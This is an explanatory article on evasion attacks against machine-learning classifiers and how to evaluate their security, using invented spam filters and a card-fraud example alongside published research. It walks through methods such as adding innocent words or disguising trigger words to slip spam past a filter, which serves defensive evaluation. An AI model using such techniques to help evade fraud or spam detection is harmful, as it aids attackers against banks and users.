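# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers and how to evaluate a classifier's security against them

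## What an evasion attack is and why ordinary testing misses it

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes an already trained classifier mislabel it. For example, a spammer might add a few harmless words to an advertisement so that a filter delivers it, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph so that an image-recognition network labels a bottle of detergent as a cup. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term most common in work on deep networks. Researchers have studied these attacks since about 2004, first on spam filters and detectors of malicious files and later on neural networks. Much of this work is about how to measure a classifier's security, because ordinary test results show very little about how it will perform against an attacker.

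### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

The simplest case is a detector with two classes, legitimate and malicious. Software first turns the object, such as an email, into a list of numbers called features. One feature might be 1 if the email contains the word "discount" and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier uses the features x to compute a single number, the discriminant function g(x), and compares it with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set the threshold at 0 in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their classifier labels an input "legitimate" if g(x) is below 0 and "malicious" otherwise.

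A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that gets through. Raising a spam filter's threshold lets more spam in and blocks less legitimate mail, so one error rate means little without the other. To account for this, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tuned each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail and then compared the false negatives.

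Suppose a spam filter has four features, one for each of four words, with these invented weights: "pills" +2.0, "discount" +1.5, "meeting" −1.2 and "thesis" −1.6. To compute g(x), the filter adds the weights of the words present and subtracts 1. A message offering discount pills scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "thesis" at the bottom, the score drops to −0.3 and the message reaches the inbox, even though it is still spam and makes the same offer. Deleting the offer would also bring the score below 0, but that would not be an attack, because the label "legitimate" would then be correct.

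Real filters of the period worked much like this. The usual choice for spam was a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words typical of legitimate mail get negative weights, so a spammer can add them to a message to lower its spam score.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack the adversary tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made this distinction in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, the first general classification of attacks on learning systems. They called attacks on training "causative" and attacks on a finished classifier "exploratory". Exploratory attacks include both evasion and probing a classifier for information.

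Evasion and poisoning attacks can look identical. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, with spam that contained an entire English dictionary. They wanted the victim to train the filter on these messages as spam, so that ordinary words would count as evidence of spam and legitimate mail would start to disappear from the inbox. It didn't matter whether the filter caught the messages themselves. About 100 of them in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most users, though the messages were enormous. At 2% of the emails, they held more than six times as many words as all the rest. So an email stuffed with innocent words is an evasion attack if the aim is to get it past the current filter, and a poisoning attack if the aim is to corrupt the next one. Industry usage has blurred this distinction. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*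 (2006) covers, under the heading of poisoning, Lowd and Meek's experiments in adding words to spam to get it past a filter.

Evasion and poisoning can share the same goal, since poisoning can also let spam through. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer whose pitch is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" She first sends the victim a harmless message containing the same words in a different order. A filter that only looks at which words occur can't tell the two messages apart, so if it trains on the harmless one as legitimate, it will later let the pitch through. Evasion differs from this kind of attack in its timing, because it targets a classifier that has already finished training.

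### Why held-out data cannot show the problem

The standard way to estimate a classifier's performance is cross-validation. The designer splits the collected data into, for example, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. Testing on a single held-out set works on the same principle. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data already collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, point out that an adversary violates this assumption. In spam filtering, legitimate mail stays the same, but the spammer rewrites the spam to get past the filter. The test data contains none of these rewritten messages, because the designer collected it before the filter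 existed. Collecting more of the same data would only give a more precise estimate of performance on mail that was not written to evade this filter.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) shows how wrong the estimate can be. Its experiments used tenfold cross-validation to test a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 spams and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate messages. When a spammer who knew the whole filter could add up to 20 words to each spam, the filter missed all 481. It still blocked only 2 legitimate messages, because the spammer had no reason to change those. Overall accuracy fell from about 97% to 83%, slightly below the score of a filter that lets every message through.

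Dalvi and colleagues thought the trouble was not concept drift, the ordinary change in data over time, because drift, unlike an attack, does not depend on the classifier. When they tested filters trained on the linguistics list on a different collection of email, those filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that second collection. Switching collections did far less harm than the twenty chosen words.

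Collected data contain traces of old attacks, so a held-out test covers those attacks to some extent, but not new ones. For example, Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it.

Ordinary testing can even favor the classifier that is easier to evade. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. At equal false positive rates, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, so anyone going by test results would choose it. They then simulated a spammer who sends test messages to the filter to find the most useful words to add. To get half of the previously blocked spam through, this spammer had to add 29 words against naive Bayes and only 9 against maximum entropy, whose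 training had given some words very large negative weights. Which filter is more secure depends on the attacker, though. A spammer who gets no feedback and works from public word counts had to add 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

One response is to wait for attacks and repair the classifier after each. Lowd and Meek also tried this. Under their strongest attack, a naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and a maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. Retraining on a sample that included attacked messages returned both filters to about their original performance. They found no other effective remedy, and they acknowledged that this one depends on the filter's owner retraining faster than spammers find new words. Retraining on incoming mail also gives attackers the access to training data that they need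 for poisoning.

A reactive race also does not have to end. Dalvi and colleagues ran theirs for many rounds. Retraining made the added words useless, so the spammer dropped them. Because the words were then missing from spam, the next retraining made them useful again, and the spammer went back to adding them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Something similar, though less regular, happened outside the laboratory. In 2005 spammers began to hide their text inside images. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that reads text in pictures, and spammers then added noise to the images.

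In their evaluation framework, Biggio and colleagues recommend that the designer instead anticipate attacks before deployment. The designer works out which attacks are plausible, simulates them on the classifier, measures the damage and, where it is serious, builds a defence. They make the fairly modest claim that this "what-if analysis" will make each real attack require more time and skill, so the system stays secure for longer with less supervision. The analysis can't cover an attack that no one thought to simulate, but it does give a numerical measure of security, provided the designer can state how the attacker chooses her changes and how large they may be.

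### The direction and the size of a change

The basic tool for choosing a change is the gradient of g, a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which g rises when that feature alone increases a little. The gradient points in the direction in which g rises fastest, so an attacker who wants a score below 0 moves in the opposite direction, in which g falls fastest. For the four-word filter, the gradient is the list of weights, (2.0, 1.5, −1.2, −1.6), for every message, so a spammer needs to rank the useful words only once ("thesis" before "meeting"). Classifiers that add up weighted features in this way are linear. In a nonlinear classifier, the slopes differ from input to input, so the attacker has to recompute them as she changes the input.

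The size of a change is usually measured with one of four norms. For example, a change that raises one feature by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves two alone is the vector (3, −4, 0, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, −4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | total change, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

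The same filter can withstand an attack of size 1 or fail badly under it, depending on the norm used to measure size. For the spam that scored 2.5, we assume for simplicity that features can take any value and that the attacker may make a change of size 1. In ℓ1, her best option is to change only "pills", the feature that affects the score most. The score falls by 2.0, to 0.5, and the filter still blocks the message. In ℓ2, she moves one unit directly against the gradient, and the score falls by the gradient's length, about 3.2, to −0.7, so the message gets through. In ℓ∞, she can shift every feature by 1, which lowers the score by 6.3, to −3.8, and the message gets through by a wide margin.

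Different norms suit different kinds of data. When features only record whether a word is present, ℓ0 and ℓ1 both equal the number of words changed. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses a weighted ℓ1, which can give more weight to changing the product's name than to changing a filler word. On images, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), limits in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ tend to produce a faint change across all pixels, while a limit in ℓ1 produces a few conspicuous specks. None of these norms measures meaning. Deleting "pills" and "discount" from the advertisement changes two words, just as adding "meeting" and "thesis" did, but the message no longer advertises anything.

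### From spam filters to deep networks, 2004 to 2014

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message counts against the spammer and each delivered message counts in her favor. Their spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek's spammer could only send messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Her search for a disguise failed to start in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter. In the remaining runs, she could disguise a spam by changing a median of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the vocabulary she tried. In more than half of those runs, the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum. Barreno and colleagues published their classification of attacks a year later.

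Nonlinear classifiers can be evaded too, but the early attacks all targeted linear filters or close relatives of them, and by about 2010 the idea had spread that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. A 2013 result seemed to support this idea. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used gradient descent on g to evade nonlinear PDF detectors, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that the kind of detector they had thought robust was also vulnerable.

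The study of evasion is at least ten years older than the result from which many papers on deep networks date the field. In that result, published in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks for recognising objects would mislabel images after changes that people could hardly see. Biggio and Roli reject the 2014 date, citing the spam work of 2004 and 2005, a 2007 workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference, and, earlier than any of these, fake fingerprints of plastic-like material that deceived biometric systems. As co-authors of the 2013 attack they have a stake in the matter, but the publication dates are not in doubt. The new finding in 2014 was that such small changes could fool the very systems that had made machine vision work.

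Biggio and Roli describe the two gradient-based discoveries as parallel, with different starting points. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what a network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label. They expected the object's shape or background to alter, but the change was almost invisible. Biggio's group wanted to get malicious files past a detector. They had already decided against the smallest change for this purpose, because an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working once the defender moves the threshold a little. For example, a filter that blocks everything from −0.5 upwards would catch the spam that scored −0.3. If the spammer had also dropped the word "discount" while still offering the pills, the message would have scored −1.8 and passed even this stricter filter.

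## Describing the attacker

Szegedy's group and Biggio's group imagined attackers with different aims, and a classifier can do well against one and badly against the other. A security result therefore means little without a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one, a claim of security is either impossible to disprove or trivially false, because an attacker without limits could flip bits in the classifier's stored weights. Anyone trying to refute the claim must also stay within the threat model. If a designer claims security against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack that exceeds this limit may be useful research, but it does not disprove the claim.

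The evaluation framework of Biggio and colleagues includes a general model of the attacker. The evaluator specifies the model's three parts and then works out how a rational attacker would change the data.

### Goal and capability

The first entry under "goal" is the kind of harm. An integrity violation gets something malicious past the classifier while the system keeps working normally for everyone else. Evasion attacks are in this category. An availability violation shuts out legitimate users, as when a poisoned spam filter blocks their mail. A privacy violation extracts confidential information, such as an enrolled user's fingerprint, from the classifier's answers to queries.

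The evaluator also records which inputs the attacker cares about. In a targeted attack she needs particular inputs to get through, such as a single email, while in an indiscriminate attack any will do. For classifiers with more than two classes, Biggio and Roli also consider which label the attacker wants. She may be content if a robot mistakes a bottle of detergent for anything else, or she may need the robot to mistake it for a cup. Many papers on deep networks, including the one by Carlini and colleagues, use "targeted" differently, to mean that the attacker wants one chosen label.

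To simulate an attack, the evaluator has to express the attacker's goal as a quantity that the attacker maximises. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, this could be the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier mislabels.

The capability part has four entries:

- whether the attacker can poison the training data or only evade the finished classifier
- whether she changes the proportions of the classes, as a spammer does by sending more spam
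- how many samples of each class she controls
- which features she can change and how far, given the constraints of the application

The spammer Dalvi described controlled all of the spam and none of the legitimate mail, and could add up to 20 words per message. Constraints on how an attacker can change a sample vary a great deal. Some features can only change together, and a malicious program must still work after it is modified.

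With the form complete, the attack becomes an optimisation problem, which Biggio and Roli write as

D* = arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D).

D is the attacker's original set of samples, and Φ(D) contains every altered version of it she can make. θ represents what she knows, and A measures how well an altered version serves her goal. If the evaluator gets Φ wrong, the simulation may include an attack nobody could carry out or omit the one a real attacker would choose.

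### Knowledge

The evaluator records under "knowledge" whether the attacker knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (for a spam filter, the word weights). This category also includes what feedback she gets from the classifier on inputs she submits.

An attacker with perfect knowledge (white box) knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. With limited knowledge (gray box), she typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. She can then collect similar data and train a surrogate classifier to attack in place of the real one. In a harder variant, she doesn't know the algorithm either. With zero knowledge (black box), she supposedly knows nothing about the system's internals and can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels or scores.

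Biggio and Roli argue that this last name is misleading, because the attacker always knows something. Anyone who attacks a classifier knows what it is for, and so roughly what data its designers trained it on. A network that tells animals apart, for example, must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features, or she will learn nothing from her queries. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behaviour, so an attacker who only adds code that never executes will learn nothing from querying them. For image classifiers, everyone knows that the features are the pixels. A zero-knowledge attacker therefore has a rough estimate of each component, and an evaluator who reports a black-box result should say what those estimates were.

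Carlini and colleagues use "zero-knowledge" differently, to mean an attacker who does not know that a defence is in place. They see no justification for studying this attacker, since withstanding one is the least a defence should do. Two of the researchers behind an earlier paper that studied such an attacker had only wanted to show that some defences failed even in that case. They now discourage others from citing the paper in support of this threat model.

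Evaluators include the perfect-knowledge case, even when such an attacker is unlikely, because it is the worst case. An attacker who knows more can still do everything a less informed one can, so a classifier that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands the others, provided they can make the same changes. A classifier that withstands only less informed attackers may still fail against a better-informed one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that white-box testing became the most common kind because the strongest attacks give the most accurate measure of a defence.

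Secrets also leak, so Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. For example, a defense may add new random noise to each input, as long as the evaluation assumes the attacker knows the noise's distribution. But it should not rely on adding a fixed secret vector to the network's output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output she expected from the one she got.

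An evaluation that reports only the perfect-knowledge case can be too pessimistic, as Huang and colleagues warned and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) later agreed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Huang and colleagues advised evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker can know and to quantify the effect of that information, which requires results for at least two levels of knowledge. Without them, a company cannot tell whether keeping its feature list confidential improves security. Classifiers can also rank differently at different levels of knowledge, as Lowd and Meek's two filters did when the spammer got no feedback.

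Some evidence also suggests that real attackers work with much less than perfect knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detectors of network intrusions, also cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients. The phishing result may understate attackers' skill, because the sample contains only pages that left the detector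 in doubt and so excludes any attack that made it confident in the wrong answer.

### The form filled in for a card thief

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to block fraudulent card payments and wants to know how well the classifier would withstand a thief who has bought 200 stolen card numbers. This example uses every part of the form.

| Entry | The card thief |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Integrity: fraudulent purchases go through |
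| Which inputs | Indiscriminate: she doesn't mind which cards work |
| Which wrong label | There is only one, "legitimate" |
| Quantity to maximise | Total value of accepted purchases |
| Training data | Unknown, but presumably past card payments |
| Features | Partly guessed: amount, merchant, time, and how these compare with the cardholder's habits |
| Algorithm and parameters | Unknown |
| Feedback | "Accepted" or "declined", with no score |
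| Influence | New transactions only |
| Class proportions | Slightly more fraud than usual, since she tries each card several times |
| Samples she controls | Her own purchases on the 200 cards |
| Features she can change | Those that depend on the amount, merchant and time of her purchase |
| Constraints | She cannot alter the cardholder's history, and the goods must be worth stealing |

The last two rows need the most care. Suppose a cardholder usually spends about $40 at a time and the thief wants a $900 laptop. One feature is the amount, 900, and another is the ratio of the amount to the cardholder's usual purchase, 22.5. If the thief settles for a $300 phone, the features fall to 300 and 7.5. She can't lower one without the other, but a tester who edits the feature vector directly could easily do so by mistake. Cutting the amount to 300 and leaving the ratio at 22.5 would make the attack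 look weaker than it is. If the tester instead lowers the ratio to 7.5 and leaves the amount at 900, the features describe a cardholder who usually spends $120, and the thief can't change the cardholder's past purchases.

The feedback entry also depends on the bank's other rules. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use only the final label "decision-based", and report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the bank blocks a card after three declines, the thief gets at most 600 declines before all her cards are blocked. The threat model should therefore include the blocking rule, even though it isn't part of the classifier.

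The bank is probably least sure of the entry for features. The thief might have bought the feature list from a former employee, which would make her a gray-box attacker. The bank can fill in the form again for this case, and a third time for perfect knowledge, without changing the goal or capability. If the bank simulates each attack equally well, any difference between the results comes from what the thief knows.

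### How large a change to allow

The form must also include a limit on how much the attacker may change an input. In the usual notation, she may replace an input x with x′ if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the size of the change and ε is the attack strength. Carlini and colleagues stress that both choices depend on the task. For the card thief, d could be the share of the purchase's value that she gives up. If she wouldn't take the risk for goods worth less than a third of what she wanted, ε is two thirds. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a range of strengths when the application doesn't determine a single value.

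For images, the convention became to place a small bound on the attacker's changes, measured in an ℓp norm. The most common choices are ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and an ℓ∞ bound caps the change to any single pixel. The bound is small so that the correct label stays the same, which lets an evaluator test thousands of altered images without anyone having to look at them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who established this measure meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. By July 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used essentially the same rules, many of them citing security as the reason.

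Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers are under any such limit. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit, and the most restricted can make only changes that no one could detect. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match only has to preserve the content, and his viewers will put up with cropping or a border. A person banned from a building where guards watch for suspicious behaviour can wear any disguise that still looks like a real face. Spammers and malware authors can build an input from nothing as long as it delivers the advertisement or does the damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, but could not find a compelling example.

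Papers on evasion attacks often use the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. An attacker who wants a crash could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. ℓp norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm.

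Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best defence then known for a standard set of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its stated ℓ∞ bound of 0.3. They ignored the bound and changed only background pixels, which left the digits readable, and the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of 6 queries. The defence's designers had claimed no protection against such changes, so the experiment doesn't refute them, but it shows that a result within a small bound can tell us little about an attacker who isn't subject to it.

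Later evidence from real attacks mostly fits the objection. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020. The attackers wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people, none of which requires staying close to an original image.

Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, concede that the ℓp threat model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well. They defend it because it defines robustness precisely, which lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. They also argue that a defence that fails within a small bound will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers, although one that succeeds there may still not be secure against them.

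The first reason seems right to us, and Gilmer and colleagues also accept that clear rules made it easier for researchers to build on each other's work. Whether the second holds depends on the application. An attacker who can upload any image file can make every small change to the pixels as well as many large ones, so a network that fails on the small changes will fail against her. The card thief can't change the cardholder's history, but a test that slightly changes every feature would, so a classifier that fails this test might still stop her. Carlini and colleagues similarly acknowledge that research often assumes direct access to the input features, which an attacker may not have in areas such as malware detection.

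Researchers also disagree about how useful a defence is if it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences against small changes cause more errors on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who changes nothing and submits images until the classifier gets one wrong. Goodfellow disagrees with this part of their paper. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. In an example from his work with Kannan and Kurakin, one defended network is a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time. An evaluator who uses this argument has to estimate how common attacks will be, and can record the estimate in the form's entry for class proportions.

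### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), published in March 2025, is meant to give researchers and industry a common vocabulary. Its catalogue entry lists a corrected file from April 2025 and an error, noted that June, that is to be fixed in a future revision. The part on predictive AI, which includes classifiers, overlaps heavily with the form. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three kinds of harm and the same division into white, gray and black box. They class evasion as an integrity violation by an attacker who controls the test data. They list black-box evasion, in which the attacker has query access, as a separate entry, and the card thief belongs there.

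Biggio and colleagues count the classifier's feedback as part of the attacker's knowledge, while NIST counts query access as a capability. NIST's black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system, a description that Biggio and Roli reject. NIST's definition of a white-box attack explicitly includes knowledge of any defences, so testing a defended classifier against an attacker unaware of the defence does not count as a white-box test. NIST also lists the energy-latency attack, which violates availability by querying a trained model in a way that increases the computation it needs. Biggio and Roli's table of attacks lists no availability attack on a trained model.

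The largest difference for an evaluator is in how the attacker's capabilities are described. NIST lists six: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, query access, and a limit on control over training labels. None of them specifies which features the attacker can change or by how much, although the document discusses such constraints for particular areas such as network traffic. The list therefore doesn't distinguish a spammer who can add one word to each message from one who can add a hundred, even though a filter might stop the first and miss everything the second sends.

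## Building the attacked test set and drawing the security curve

To test a classifier against the attacker in a threat model, the evaluator needs data like those the classifier would receive under attack. The test set needs legitimate inputs as well as attacks, because the classifier still has to let legitimate inputs through. Biggio and colleagues therefore mix attacks with collected data, using a simple model of the data and an algorithm that draws test samples from it.

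### A flag for manipulated samples

Each sample in the model has a list of features X, a label Y (L for legitimate or M for malicious) and a flag A, which is true if the attacker has manipulated the sample. The joint distribution is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A).

Here p(Y) gives the proportions of the two classes, p(A | Y) gives the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X | Y, A) gives the distribution of features among samples with a given label and flag. The evaluator takes all three from the threat model. In the card thief's threat model, the entry on class proportions sets p(Y), the entry on the samples she controls sets p(A | Y), and the entries on features and constraints determine p(X | Y, A) when A is true.

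The model keeps the stationarity assumption of cross-validation only for samples that the attacker leaves alone, and for the class proportions if she doesn't change them. The malicious class then becomes a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

p(X | M) = p(A true | M) p(X | M, A true) + p(A false | M) p(X | M, A false).

The overall detection rate is a weighted average in the same way. Suppose a bank's classifier catches 90% of ordinary fraud but only 20% of fraud by thieves who adapt to it. If adaptive thieves commit a tenth of all fraud, the classifier catches 83% overall. If they commit half, it catches 55%. The bank can only guess at this share, so the overall rate is hard to interpret on its own. Biggio and colleagues avoid the guess in their two evasion experiments by setting p(A true | M) to 1, so that every malicious test sample is an attack. A bank that did the same would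 measure the 20% directly, and could combine it with the 90% to calculate the overall rate for any share it thought plausible.

The model can also represent several attacks at once, with one flag for each. For example, a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint would need one flag for a fake face and another for a fake fingerprint.

### From the threat model to a test set

The algorithm builds a data set one sample at a time:

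1. Draw a label y from p(Y).
2. Draw a flag a from p(A | Y = y).
3. Draw features x from p(X | Y = y, A = a). If there is no formula for this distribution, pick a sample at random from a stored pool with that label and flag, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
4. Add x and y to the data set, and repeat until the set is large enough.

The pools of untouched samples come directly from the collected data. The evaluator can fill the pools of manipulated samples using any technique for simulating attacks, including those researchers had already devised for spam or network traffic. Some techniques produce only one altered version of each malicious sample. With 200 malicious samples, a test set of 10,000 attacks would then repeat each altered version about 50 times and be no more informative than one that included each version once.

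Biggio and colleagues place the algorithm third in a procedure of four steps:

1. **Scenario.** Complete the threat model and work out the attacker's best strategy, including how she changes the class proportions, what fraction of each class she manipulates and what she does to the features.
2. **Data model.** Translate the strategy into the three distributions, separately for training and test data, and fill any pools that the algorithm needs.
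3. **Construction.** Split the collected data into one or more pairs of training and test sets, as for cross-validation, and use the algorithm to rebuild whichever sets the attack affects.
4. **Measurement.** Train on each training set, test on its partner, and average the results.

An evasion attack affects only the test data, which simplifies the procedure. The training set and the legitimate test samples stay as collected. If every malicious sample is an attack, the algorithm draws from two pools, and the evaluator could get the same result on average by replacing each malicious test sample with its altered version. The evaluator needs to train the classifier only once and can then test it against attacks of any size. Poisoning takes more work. In an experiment on a network intrusion detector, Biggio and colleagues left the test data alone and added more and more malicious samples to the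 training set, up to half of the total, so they had to retrain the detector for each amount.

### A spam filter attacked by hand

A small linear filter shows how to produce attacked samples and turn the results into a curve. It has six words, with these invented weights: "free" +2.0, "prize" +1.9, "winner" +1.5, "click" +0.8, "thesis" −1.6 and "meeting" −1.2. Like the earlier four-word filter, it subtracts 1.0 from the sum of the weights and blocks a message that scores 0 or more. The test set contains three spams:

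- Spam A contains "winner" and "click" and scores 1.3.
- Spam B contains "free", "winner" and "click" and scores 3.3.
- Spam C contains "free", "prize", "winner" and "click" and scores 5.2.

The spammer knows the weights and may change up to n_max words per message. She can add a word, or disguise one that is already there, for example by writing "fr3e", which a person can still read but the filter doesn't recognise. She wants the lowest score she can get:

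minimise Σ wᵢ x′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max,

where wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are 1 or 0 depending on whether the filter finds the word before and after the attack.

Because the filter is linear, the spammer can lower the score the most by considering words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and making each change that lowers the score until she has made n_max changes. For Spam B, she first disguises "free", which lowers the score to 1.3. She skips "prize" because the message doesn't contain it and adding it would raise the score. She then adds "thesis", which lowers the score to −0.3, and the message gets through. Spam A needs only one change, adding "thesis". Spam C needs three, disguising "free" and "prize" and adding "thesis".

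| n_max | Spam A | Spam B | Spam C | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3/3 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 0/3 |

The first and last columns give the security evaluation curve, which shows the classifier's performance at each attack strength. The value at strength 0 is the ordinary test result. If the attack is optimal, the curve can't rise as strength increases, because a spammer who may change three words can also choose to change only two. Biggio and Roli recommend drawing the whole curve because a classifier that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger.

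The spammer keeps lowering the score after a message has got through, in case the owner moves the threshold.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the owner of the six-word filter lowers its threshold from 0 to −0.5. A spam that previously passed with a score of −0.3 now needs one more change, so the filter detects all three spams at n_max = 1, two at n_max = 2 and one at n_max = 3. The filter seems more secure with the same weights, but it also blocks more legitimate mail. For example, an email from a colleague that contains "click" and none of the other five words scores −0.2 and is now blocked.

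A fair comparison between filters therefore needs the same false positive rate for each, as in Lowd and Meek's tests. The evaluator fixes the rate at, say, 1% and counts the false negatives or, equivalently, the share of spam caught. Because an evasion attack doesn't change legitimate mail, the same threshold applies to the whole curve. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) uses this measure on the grounds that classifiers with higher false positive rates may be easier to evade. This reason is puzzling, because moving a single filter's threshold to allow more false positives makes that filter harder to evade.

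This measure suits applications whose owner knows how many false alarms users will tolerate. The tolerable rate varies a lot. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022), a study of Windows malware detection, uses 1%. According to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), experts on anti-virus software put the tolerable rate at about 0.01% or lower.

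If the owner hasn't chosen a false positive rate, the evaluator can average the detection rate over many of them. A ROC curve plots the share of malicious inputs caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random legitimate one. The full area includes thresholds that no one would use, such as one that blocks half of all legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore use AUC10%, the area for false positive rates from 0 to 10%, which is 0.1 for a perfect filter.

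An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A test set contains 100 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, and before the attack every spam email scores higher than every legitimate one. The spammer then lowers each spam email's score to just below the scores of the 10 highest-scoring legitimate emails, but still above those of the other 90.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
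|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy at 1% false positives | 99% | 90% |
| AUC10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Spam caught at 1% false positives | 100% | 0% |

The filter no longer catches any spam at any false positive rate below 10%, even though the values in the first two rows still look fairly good. Full AUC stays high because the spams still score higher than most legitimate mail. Accuracy stays high because most of the test set is legitimate mail, which the attack doesn't change. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* rejects both measures for realistic tests of malware detectors, for much the same reasons.

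AUC10% can also mislead if its range is too wide for the application. False positive rates below 1 in 10,000 make up a thousandth of the range from 0 to 10%. An anti-virus engine whose users tolerate only those rates could detect no malware at them and still lose at most 0.0001 of a possible 0.1. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area only up to a false positive rate that is manageable in practice.

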